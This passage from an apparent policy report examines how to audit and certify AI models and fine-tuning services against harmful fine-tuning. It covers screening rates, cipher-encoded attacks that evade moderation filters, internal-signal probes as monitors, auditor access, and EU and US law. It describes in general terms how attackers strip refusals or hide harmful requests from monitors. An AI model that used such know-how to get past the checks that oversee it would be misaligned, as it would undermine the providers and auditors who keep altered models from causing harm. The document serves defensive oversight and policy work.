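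Given these numbers, the agent is a poor basis for rejecting jobs automatically but a reasonable way to choose jobs for human review. At an hour per job, one person could review the 1,055 flagged jobs in about seven months, which a large provider could staff. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.056%. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, an auditor would need to test about 5,300 harmless jobs and see no false alarms.

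Missed jobs are also a problem, which is why customer checks matter. If each harmful job has a 43.8% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, an attacker who submits three has an 82% chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker who submits five has a 94% chance. A provider can keep the chance much closer to 44% if it bans customers after their first confirmed attack and can recognise them under new names.

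### Monitoring the model in use

Once the fine-tuned model is running, the provider can monitor the requests it receives and the answers it gives. This monitoring can catch a harmful model that passed every earlier check, because the attacker eventually has to use it. But the provider cannot see what the customer does with an answer, and cannot take back an answer it has already sent.

Ordinary filters fail if the attacker and the model communicate in encoded text. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B on ordinary data and on harmful data in seven encodings, then measured how many encoded harmful requests four kinds of monitor recognised.

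| Monitor | Harmful requests recognised (lowest and highest of seven encodings) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% to 0.2% |
| A separate Claude model, told to look for codes | 45.8% to 100% |
| The altered model, asked to judge the request itself | 87.4% to 99.9% |
| A probe of the model's internal signals | 96.8% to 100% |

The probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the signals in one layer of the model to estimate the probability that a request is harmful. The model has to decode an encoded request to answer it, and the probe seems to detect the decoded meaning, which a text-only filter cannot. The probe adds very little computation, but only someone with access to the model's internal signals can run it.

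Youstra and colleagues trained the probe on four of the encodings. On the other three, it detected 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of harmful requests. A probe trained only on plain text did much worse, so the provider has to anticipate this class of attack, though apparently not the exact encoding. On the ordinary fine-tuned models, the probe classified at least 99.6% of requests correctly.

The probe was not tested against attackers who know about it and train their model to evade it. At least 100 independent patterns in the model's signals predicted harm, so a single probe could miss harm that appears only in the patterns it doesn't use. The probe's detection rate can't be compared with the auditing agent's, because the probe judges single requests in one class of attack, while the agent judges whole fine-tuning jobs across several classes.

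False alarms matter for monitors too. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a service that handles ten million harmless requests a day would interrupt 10,000 of them.

### Who offers fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which supplied much of the evidence above, to ordinary customers. According to OpenAI's schedule, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027.

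Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of OpenAI models through its Foundry service. In May 2026, it listed the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini and several open-weight models, with GPT-5 available to selected customers. For one version of GPT-4o, Microsoft promised training until at least the end of September 2026 and said that deployed models would run until 31 March 2027. Customers could still be using fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers more than two months after OpenAI has shut down its own. A certificate for OpenAI's controls would not cover those copies, so it has to name the service as well as the model.

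Tessl, a software company, writes that businesses can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. This account is second-hand and doesn't specify the model versions or the safety checks.

| Provider | Fine-tuning offered | Stated checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Existing active customers only, until 6 January 2027 | Tests of the altered model in 13 categories before deployment (June 2026) |
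| Microsoft | GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini, GPT-5 for selected customers, several open-weight models (May 2026) | Screening of training data and tests of the altered model before deployment (March 2025) |

In these documents, both companies describe what they check but publish no detection or false-alarm rates, so a customer or regulator can learn that a control exists but not how well it works.

### What an auditor could verify

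In the most direct test, the auditor uses ordinary customer accounts to submit a mix of malicious and harmless fine-tuning jobs, and records which ones the provider stops, at which stage and after how long. If a malicious job gets through, the auditor sends the altered model harmful requests to see whether the provider's monitoring catches them.

Egler and colleagues came close to running such a test. They created all eight malicious models through OpenAI's live service and report that the models evaded its existing defences. This shows that the attacks were possible in 2025 but gives no detection rate, because the researchers included only attacks that worked. To measure one, an auditor would have to count every job, including those the provider stopped.

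The strength of the certificate's claim depends on how many jobs the auditor plants. If the auditor plants 59 malicious jobs and the provider stops them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that the provider stops at least 95% of jobs drawn from the same mixture. At $120 per job, this test would cost about $7,000. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the auditor would need to run 299 harmless jobs without a false alarm, which would cost about $36,000. The result applies only to attacks like those the auditor planted, so the mixture should include unpublished attacks as well as ones the provider could have prepared for. The certificate should give a separate rate for each class of attack, because attackers will look for the class that the provider stops least often.

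The staff and systems that review fine-tuning jobs should not be able to recognise the accounts an auditor uses for planted jobs, or the provider could give those accounts special attention. A few people at the provider still have to know about the test, so that nobody reports the auditor to the police. The auditor also has to delete the harmful models afterwards and keep the models' answers confidential.

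Logs provide evidence about real customers' jobs. OpenAI records the results of its safety tests in the history of each fine-tuning job, including which categories failed. An auditor could draw a random sample of jobs, compare the recorded scores with the pass marks, and confirm that no failed model went into use. OpenAI also keeps copies of the model from the last three passes through the training data, so an auditor with access could repeat some of the tests. An auditor cannot use logs to find an attack that every control missed, and a provider could leave out embarrassing entries. The auditor can check for omissions by looking for the planted jobs, whose dates and contents it already knows.

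Certification should include a separate requirement for how quickly the provider suspends harmful models. A provider might eventually detect every harmful model, but only after each one has answered hundreds of requests. By then, the attacker may have everything they wanted. The auditor should measure the time from the first harmful answer to the model's suspension, and report both the typical and the slowest case.

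All of these results can change without a public announcement. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a model failed the safety tests although the same data and settings had passed before. A reply says that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. The report is unverified. An auditor could detect such changes by rerunning a fixed set of malicious and harmless jobs at regular intervals. If more harmless jobs fail, the controls have become stricter or less accurate. If more malicious jobs pass, the certificate should lapse until the provider fixes the problem.

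The auditor should also repeat the full test whenever the provider adds a base model, changes the training method or replaces a filter. A more capable model may learn codes that an older one could not, and a probe trained on one model's internal signals may not work on another's.

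## Who could carry out the audit, and with what access?

Government institutes are best placed to test whether an altered model could help someone build a weapon, because they can draw on classified knowledge. Non-profit evaluators and commercial auditors could do most of the other tests, if developers let them train the model before its release. The audit rules that American lawmakers and the White House adopted in 2026 mostly concern whether a company's safety procedures work and comply with the law, and are not designed for such tests.

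### What the auditor needs

The auditor needs the weights, or a way to train the model on the developer's machines, early enough for a bad result to stop the release. The auditor must also test the model without any external filters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the weights can easily disable these filters, so a test with them on would measure protection that an attacker can remove.

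Computing is a small obstacle for small models. A search like the one in *TamperBench*, with 320 training runs on an 8-billion-parameter model, would take at most about 15 days on one GPU, or a day on sixteen. Very large models are much harder to test. Training all of a model's weights usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, the adjustments to them and the training program's running averages. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, that comes to

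$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 16 \text{ bytes} \approx 45 \text{ terabytes}$$

which would fill 560 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. At $3 an hour per GPU, they would cost about $40,000 a day, and few auditors could book that many connected machines at short notice. Training a small add-on takes much less memory, but an auditor who tried only that would leave out a class of tampering.

An auditor who tests for dangerous abilities also has to keep the test materials and any resulting models secure. The questions and training data for a serious biology test could help an attacker, and if the harmful fine-tuning works, the test produces a dangerous model.

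Finally, the auditor has to be free to publish a failure. Suppose a model has a serious weakness that any one auditor would miss 30% of the time. If auditors' mistakes are independent, a developer who hires three of them in confidence has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of getting at least one clean report. The developer can then publish only that report. A simple remedy would be to announce each audit before it starts, so that people can see when a result is missing.

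### Why querying the model is not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need deeper access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal signals, and fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers material around the model, such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

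An auditor with only black-box access cannot fine-tune the model, and so cannot test its tamper resistance. Casper, Ezell and colleagues give two broader reasons to distrust black-box audits. Queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. A developer who knows the test prompts can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

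White-box access may not be enough if the developer gives no other help. Fine-tuning usually requires carefully configured code and settings, which developers often take weeks or months to work out. An auditor who has to start from scratch may report that the model resisted an attack when the attack failed only because its settings were wrong. The auditor therefore needs the developer's code almost as much as the weights.

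*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit requires at least black-box access. Such access carries fewer risks than deeper access, works for any kind of model, and gives results that match how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage applies to a chatbot on the developer's servers, but not to an open-weight model that attackers will use in altered form. The paper does not settle which audits need deeper access, but an audit of tamper resistance clearly does.

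### Access without handing over the weights

Developers can object that white-box audits could leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper, Ezell and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this risk. The auditor could run any test on the model through an interface that prevents copying the weights. In one proposal, auditors first develop their tests on mock versions of the model and data, which they can access fully, and then submit the tests to be run on the real ones.

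Such an interface is hard to design. A small subset of the weights would probably tell an auditor little, while the results of some calculations on the weights could let the auditor reconstruct them. An ordinary fine-tuning API would also be too restrictive, because its filters might reject the harmful data and the auditor could not edit the weights directly. The auditor therefore could not run tests on rewritten weights, like those of Rosati, Carbo and colleagues.

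Auditors could instead work in a secure room at the developer's premises. Other fields have precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and, in the United States, must follow common standards and legal rules on conflicts of interest. Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

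The risk of leaks is a weaker objection to giving auditors the weights of an open-weight model, because the developer plans to publish them anyway. The risk matters most if the model fails the audit, because a leak would then release a model that was supposed to be withheld.

Publishing the model's weights also makes the audit easier to check. Other researchers can repeat the tests, and if the auditor records a digital fingerprint of the tested file, anyone can confirm that the developer released the same file. People outside the company can't do either with a closed model.

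Later proposals focus more on timing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, calls for deep, secure and timely access. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues recommend research on staged release, in which a developer offers partial access before publishing the weights. An auditor could run a full test in that interval, provided the developer had not already committed to a release date.

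### Government institutes, non-profits and companies

Evaluators outside government can do some of the testing related to national security. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran useful biology tests on OpenAI's gpt-oss. The British government therefore overstated the point in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* when it argued that only governments can run such evaluations, because they require very sensitive knowledge. But an evaluator without clearance cannot compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons, and may not know which missing step matters most.

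AISI has experience testing models before release. In 2024, it and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a model from Anthropic. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes a presidential order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary review of leading models before release. But developers can decline the review, and those least confident in their models have the most reason to do so.

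Government institutes do not depend on fees from the companies they test, but they depend on ministers, who may want their country's AI industry to succeed. Certification would also be a new role for AISI. According to techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, the institute did not intend its evaluations to certify that models were safe. It planned to publish only selected results and to keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. A certificate needs more openness. The institute could publish the classes of tampering it tests, the attacker budget and the pass mark, while keeping the prompts and training data secret.

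Non-profits such as METR and SecureBio have relevant skills and often have less financial interest in the result than a paid auditor. But they usually rely on the developer's goodwill for access. When METR reviewed the gpt-oss tests, for instance, it never learned OpenAI's thresholds for High capability. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may also find it harder to get access to the next model.

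Commercial auditors could expand more quickly if the law created demand. Accounting firms are used to confidential records and conflict-of-interest rules, but probably few employ people who can attack a language model well. Security companies do, as Alice and Mindgard have shown. The main weakness of commercial auditors is that, if the developer chooses and pays them, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one, even when the fee does not depend on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats this "auditee pays" arrangement as a risk and considers alternatives, such as having developers pay a regulator, which then assigns the auditor.

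No single kind of auditor is strong in every respect, so it would make sense to divide the work. A non-profit or a company could measure whether refusals survive fine-tuning, which doesn't require classified information. A government institute could then test the most harmful fine-tuned copies for dangerous biological or cyber abilities. AISI says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it sees great value in having evaluators approach the same risks from several angles.

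### AISI's principles and the assurance levels

An auditor also needs a method that others can follow. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, and gathers evidence that they work. It then plans how to keep assessing them after deployment, and finally explains why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

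The institute defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Tamper resistance fits that definition, and the first steps are easy to apply to it. For an open-weight model, the requirement would be that no attacker within a stated budget can make the model exceed a stated level of danger. Assessment after deployment is harder to apply, because the developer can only test its own copy and watch for new attacks.

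The institute has also published a worked example of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe. A safety case would suit a certificate because it requires the developer to write down the assumptions that an auditor should challenge.

"Independently audited" can mean anything from a few days of queries to months inside the company. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Readers of an audit report could then see how much scrutiny the audit involved.

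A certificate should state both the assurance level, which describes how thoroughly the auditor examined the company and its claims, and the attacker budget, which describes how hard the auditor attacked the model. An auditor could have complete access for a year and still learn little about tamper resistance from attacks that cost $3 each.

### The American audit rules of 2026

Illinois has gone furthest, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. California followed in September with two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The White House accord of 29 September is a voluntary agreement with six companies.

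| Rule | Who is covered | What the auditor examines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer's compliance with the Act | Compulsory annual audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who seek a state designation | Risks of an AI system or model | Voluntary; designation rules due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers or conducts a "covered AI audit" | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 |
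| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Voluntary |

The Illinois audit is of the company, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a check on the developer's compliance. The official summary, on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), lists developers' duties, including publishing a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It also lists requirements for auditors' access and the publication of results, but doesn't mention fine-tuning. If a developer commits to worst-case fine-tuning tests in its framework, the auditor could presumably check whether it ran them, but without that commitment the auditor would have much less to check.

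An annual audit is also poorly timed for open weights, because a developer could release a model the day after one audit and almost a year before the next. By then, people could have made and shared thousands of altered copies. The revenue threshold, which MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) describes as deliberately narrow, leaves out smaller developers, although their weights are just as easy to copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the rest of the law takes effect a year before the audit requirement.

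California's SB 813 comes closer to a scheme that could test models. By 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency has to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants have to propose their own metrics and methods, so one could propose fine-tuning tests, but the full text, on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't mention them. It also refers to models "in operation", which fits poorly with testing before release.

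SB 813 doesn't require anyone to use a designated auditor. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, an audit that followed one of the identified standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case, which gives developers some incentive to commission an audit. Under the designation criteria, a developer may pay the auditor reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This prevents a developer from directly buying a pass, but the developer could still choose a more lenient auditor the following year.

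AB 1405 adds a public register of auditors and bans unregistered auditors from offering or conducting covered audits. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and AB 1405 presumably uses the same definition. A purely technical test of an altered model might therefore fall outside the ban. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it, and they may not audit a company in which they have an interest that would impair their judgement. An earlier version of the bill would have banned such jobs for twelve months after the audit. The digest of the enacted version lists only the ban during the audit, so auditors may be free to join the company afterwards.

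In the White House accord, the six companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The auditor assesses the companies' own controls in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*, 2026). A company could ask its auditor to test tamper resistance, but the auditor clause does not require this. Moonshot AI and Z.ai, the developers of two leading open-weight models, did not sign.

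The accord was still voluntary in late October, though it leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law. At that time, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) described a new federal task force due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The deadline would be about the start of February 2027 if counted from its announcement on 4 October.

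### A comparison with Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products such as smart cards and network equipment. It shows how a certificate can be useful without guaranteeing that nobody will ever break the product.

Before testing starts, the developer writes a document called a security target, which specifies the exact version of the product, the threats it should resist and its conditions of use. For many kinds of product, the developer can follow a published template. A licensed laboratory then tests the product, overseen by a national certification body that issues the certificate. The developer normally pays the laboratory but can't get a certificate from it alone. AI auditing could copy this arrangement to reduce the problem of lenient auditors.

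Common Criteria also has something close to an attacker budget. To rate how difficult an attack is, evaluators consider the time it takes and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to access it, and equipment. For an open-weight model, knowledge and opportunity add almost no difficulty, because the attacker can learn a great deal by studying the weights and has unlimited opportunity to work on a private copy. Nearly all the difficulty has to come from time, expertise and equipment, plus training data, which Common Criteria doesn't list as a separate factor.

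A Common Criteria certificate normally lasts five years and covers only the version that the laboratory tested. When the product changes, the developer can either show that the change is minor or submit the new version for another evaluation. The certificate covers resistance only to the attacks considered at the time, so a new attack doesn't make the old test result false. The developer can repair the product and have it reassessed. Under the European Union's version of the scheme, authorities can also suspend or withdraw a certificate.

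### When a certificate should expire

Five years would be far too long for a tamper-resistance certificate to remain valid. Even one year would be generous for a certificate that relies on a recent defence, given how quickly outsiders found weaknesses in TAR and SEAM.

Six months would be a more reasonable starting point for how long a leading open-weight model's certificate should last, since Barry's estimate suggests that a comparable model without the defence could appear in about that time. A certificate that relies on the model being too weak to cause serious harm might last longer.

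Some events should trigger a review before the certificate expires. The clearest is a published attack that succeeds within the certified budget. The auditor should then repeat the attack on a stored copy of the model and, if it works, withdraw the certificate. The release of a similar model with weaker safeguards should also trigger a review. Budgets stated only in dollars also need updating, because the same amount will buy a stronger attack as computing gets cheaper.

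Withdrawing a fine-tuning service's certificate can have an immediate effect, because the provider can stop accepting jobs until it fixes the problem. Withdrawing an open-weight model's certificate doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. But a company choosing a model for a school tutor can still take the withdrawal as a warning, and the developer learns not to reuse the defence unchanged in the next release.

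## Does any law now require resistance to fine-tuning?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China sets a level of resistance to fine-tuning that a model must reach before release. The EU comes closest, because its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code that many of them use to comply mentions fine-tuning attacks. California and New York require large developers to disclose how they manage risk. China's binding rules apply to public AI services, not to published weights.

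Under a duty to resist, a model would fail if an attacker with a stated budget could make it exceed a stated level of harm. A duty to assess requires the developer to look for such risks and act on what it finds. A duty to disclose only requires the developer to publish what it did, so a company could comply by describing the tests it ran, even if it never tested its model by fine-tuning it to be dangerous.

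### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and are built into other companies' products. The strictest rules apply to models "with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate others.

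According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of these models have four extra duties: to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; to assess and mitigate systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model against theft. Article 55 of the Act, which contains these duties, does not mention fine-tuning. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk, but a recital only helps to interpret a duty. Still, a developer that tested only the unaltered copy of an open-weight model would struggle to argue that it had assessed the risks of releasing the weights.

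These duties also apply to openly released models, although open release removes some others. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that developers of open-source models need not prepare technical documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model, and that developers based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. The exemption is based on the benefits of open models for research and the transparency that comes with publishing the weights. Neither makes a dangerous model less dangerous, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

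The duties can also apply to developers outside the EU. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository for download in the EU, the developer normally counts as the model's provider, the Act's term for the company responsible, and the company that runs the repository does not. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, have until August 2027 to comply with whichever duties apply to them.

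A certificate of tamper resistance would not take a model out of the systemic-risk class. A developer can argue that its model lacks the capabilities that define the class, but the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exclusion. Safeguards count only once the model is in the class, as part of how the developer reduces the risk.

The class has two gaps that matter for open weights. Many small models fall below the compute threshold. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a model with 30 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, reaches 10²⁵ operations only after

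$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times (3 \times 10^{10})} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{13} \text{ tokens}$$

or 56 trillion, several times the 15 trillion assumed earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model.

The other gap arises because the class is defined by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the required level of capability to rise over time. An open-weight model six months behind the best closed ones could therefore fall outside the class while being as dangerous as a closed model that was inside it six months earlier. The compute presumption limits this problem for now, since a developer has to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold doesn't belong in the class. But the threshold may change. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that hundreds of models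 could soon exceed the threshold, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

### What "sufficiently robust" leaves open

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how a developer can meet its systemic-risk duties, mentions fine-tuning attacks by name. Measure 5.1 of its safety chapter calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", given how the developer releases the model. The same safeguard could therefore be enough for a model behind an API but too weak for one that anyone can download.

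Other parts of the chapter make this close to a worst-case fine-tuning test. Developers must test their safeguards against fine-tuning attacks, and the more their case for release relies on those safeguards, the more thorough the testing must be. When they measure a model's dangerous abilities, they must match the skills of the people who might misuse it, and the chapter gives fine-tuning as one way to do this. It also lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a possible source of systemic risk.

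But the chapter sets no attacker budget, number of trials or maximum score. Safeguards are sufficient if they keep the model's risks "acceptable" under criteria the developer writes. For the most serious risks, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, the criteria must include measurable levels of capability, with at least one the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case safeguards fail. In the notation used earlier, the developer proposes both the harm threshold φ and the attack length T.

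The chapter does not settle in advance what attacker budget developers should test against, so two developers could read it very differently. One might test against a hobbyist who spends $3.40 and another against a well-funded group that spends $1 million, and both could call their safeguards sufficient. The first would have to explain why nobody better equipped would misuse the model.

A developer can also satisfy the chapter with a model that has no tamper resistance, if the model is too weak to be dangerous once its refusals are removed. OpenAI made this kind of argument for gpt-oss. If the altered model is dangerous and no safeguard holds, the developer should restrict the release or not release the model. The chapter's examples of safeguards include not publishing the weights at first. Given how current defences perform, the duty could in practice limit how capable an open-weight model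 may be. That would constrain developers more than a formal duty to resist fine-tuning that they could meet with a weak test.

The chapter requires developers' testing to be at least state of the art, which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. This should rule out a test that omits published attacks.

Developers report their results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when its abilities are fully drawn out, describe each safeguard's limits, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test. It is due by release, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. If the model's weights are open, altered copies could spread during those three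 weeks.

Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too, with access to the version that has the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. A developer can skip outside evaluators if it looks for qualified ones and finds none, or if the model is "similarly safe" to one already assessed. To qualify as similarly safe, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not differ from it in any way that could materially raise the risk. A company would probably struggle to use its own closed model as the comparison for an open release, because publishing the weights could materially raise the risk.

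A developer has to update its report if someone later breaks a safeguard and this undermines the developer's reasons for calling the risk acceptable. The chapter also tells developers to withdraw or recall a model if necessary, which is of little use for open weights.

Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Only harmonised standards, the formal European technical standards meant to replace the code, would create a legal presumption of compliance. Such a standard could specify an attacker budget, which would give auditors something definite to certify.

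### When someone who alters a model becomes responsible

A downstream modifier can become the provider of the altered model. The European Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it uses computing power:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

The earlier example model, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train. Someone who modifies it becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 2.4 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $500,000 at the speed and price assumed before. The longest attack in *TamperBench* used about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/150,000 of that threshold.

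If the modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which would cost about $7 million. An attacker with $1 million could afford only a seventh of that. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations.

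Harmful fine-tuning therefore almost never meets the test, even when it removes every refusal, because the amount of compute used is a reasonable sign that a model has gained new abilities but a poor sign that it has lost its safeguards. The wording about a significant change in systemic risk could in principle cover an attack that uses little compute, and the one-third figure is only indicative. But in its FAQ, the Commission describes crossing that figure as the specific case in which a modifier becomes a provider, and says that most fine-tuning will not count. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

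The Commission justifies the test by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification changes the risk. This implies that the developer can foresee how smaller modifications change it. On that reading, the original developer's risk assessment should cover fine-tuning attacks that use little compute, which is consistent with the code. The guidelines do not state this conclusion.

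Even without a compute test, the rule would miss many attackers. A provider must supply the model in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads an altered copy for free may not qualify. With a fine-tuning API, it can also be unclear whether the customer or the company running the service made the change. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor, which suggests that it was the company.

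### Signatories and the first enforcement steps

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. They include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI, all of which have released open-weight models, as well as Anthropic and Amazon. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek are not on the list. TechInformed reports that Meta called the code too restrictive.

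Many of the leading open-weight developers have therefore not committed under the code to testing fine-tuning attacks. They still have duties under the Act if their models qualify. The Commission expects companies outside the code to explain how else they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and says they may get more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that hasn't signed could still face questions about fine-tuning.

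The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. It first used the mildest of its powers, sending formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August and says that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August as the date.

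According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but a senior official reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Such an evaluation could include fine-tuning the model, and would probably show more clearly than the code's wording what "sufficiently" means.

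A separate EU ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) describes it as covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban should apply to a company that turns an open-weight image model into an app for this purpose, but that is different from requiring the original developer to make the model hard to alter. The Commission is taking comments until January 2027 on how to apply the ban.

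### California's vetoed bill

California came closer than the EU to holding developers responsible for altered copies of their models. Its legislature passed the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047) in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, as well as their "derivatives", including copies that someone else had fine-tuned. Before release, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards that prevented the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer's written safety plan would have had to explain how its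 tests dealt with changes made after training.

Under the bill, responsibility passed to the modifier only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. At the price assumed earlier, that much computing would cost about $62 million. The compute limit was nearly a third of the minimum for a covered model, so it resembles the Commission's later test, but the bill was clearer about fine-tuning below the limit. An attacker could remove a model's refusals for a few dollars, and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care for the altered copy, because it counted as a derivative.

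Open-weight developers and many academics objected that nobody can foresee or control what others do with published weights. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in Fortune that the bill would punish the original developer for other people's misuse. She also warned that its requirement for a way to shut models down would discourage open release. Meta also opposed the bill.

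Amendments met part of this criticism by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control and adding the limits on fine-tuning. "Reasonable care" is also less than a guarantee, and a developer could have met that standard by showing that an altered copy was too weak to cause critical harm. The objection still has force for a dangerous model, because defences are so weak that reasonable care might have meant keeping the weights private. Supporters could reply that only the original developer can test the model before everyone has it.

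Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in high-risk settings. Neither objection concerned altered copies, so the veto did not settle whether developers should be responsible for them.

### What California and New York require instead

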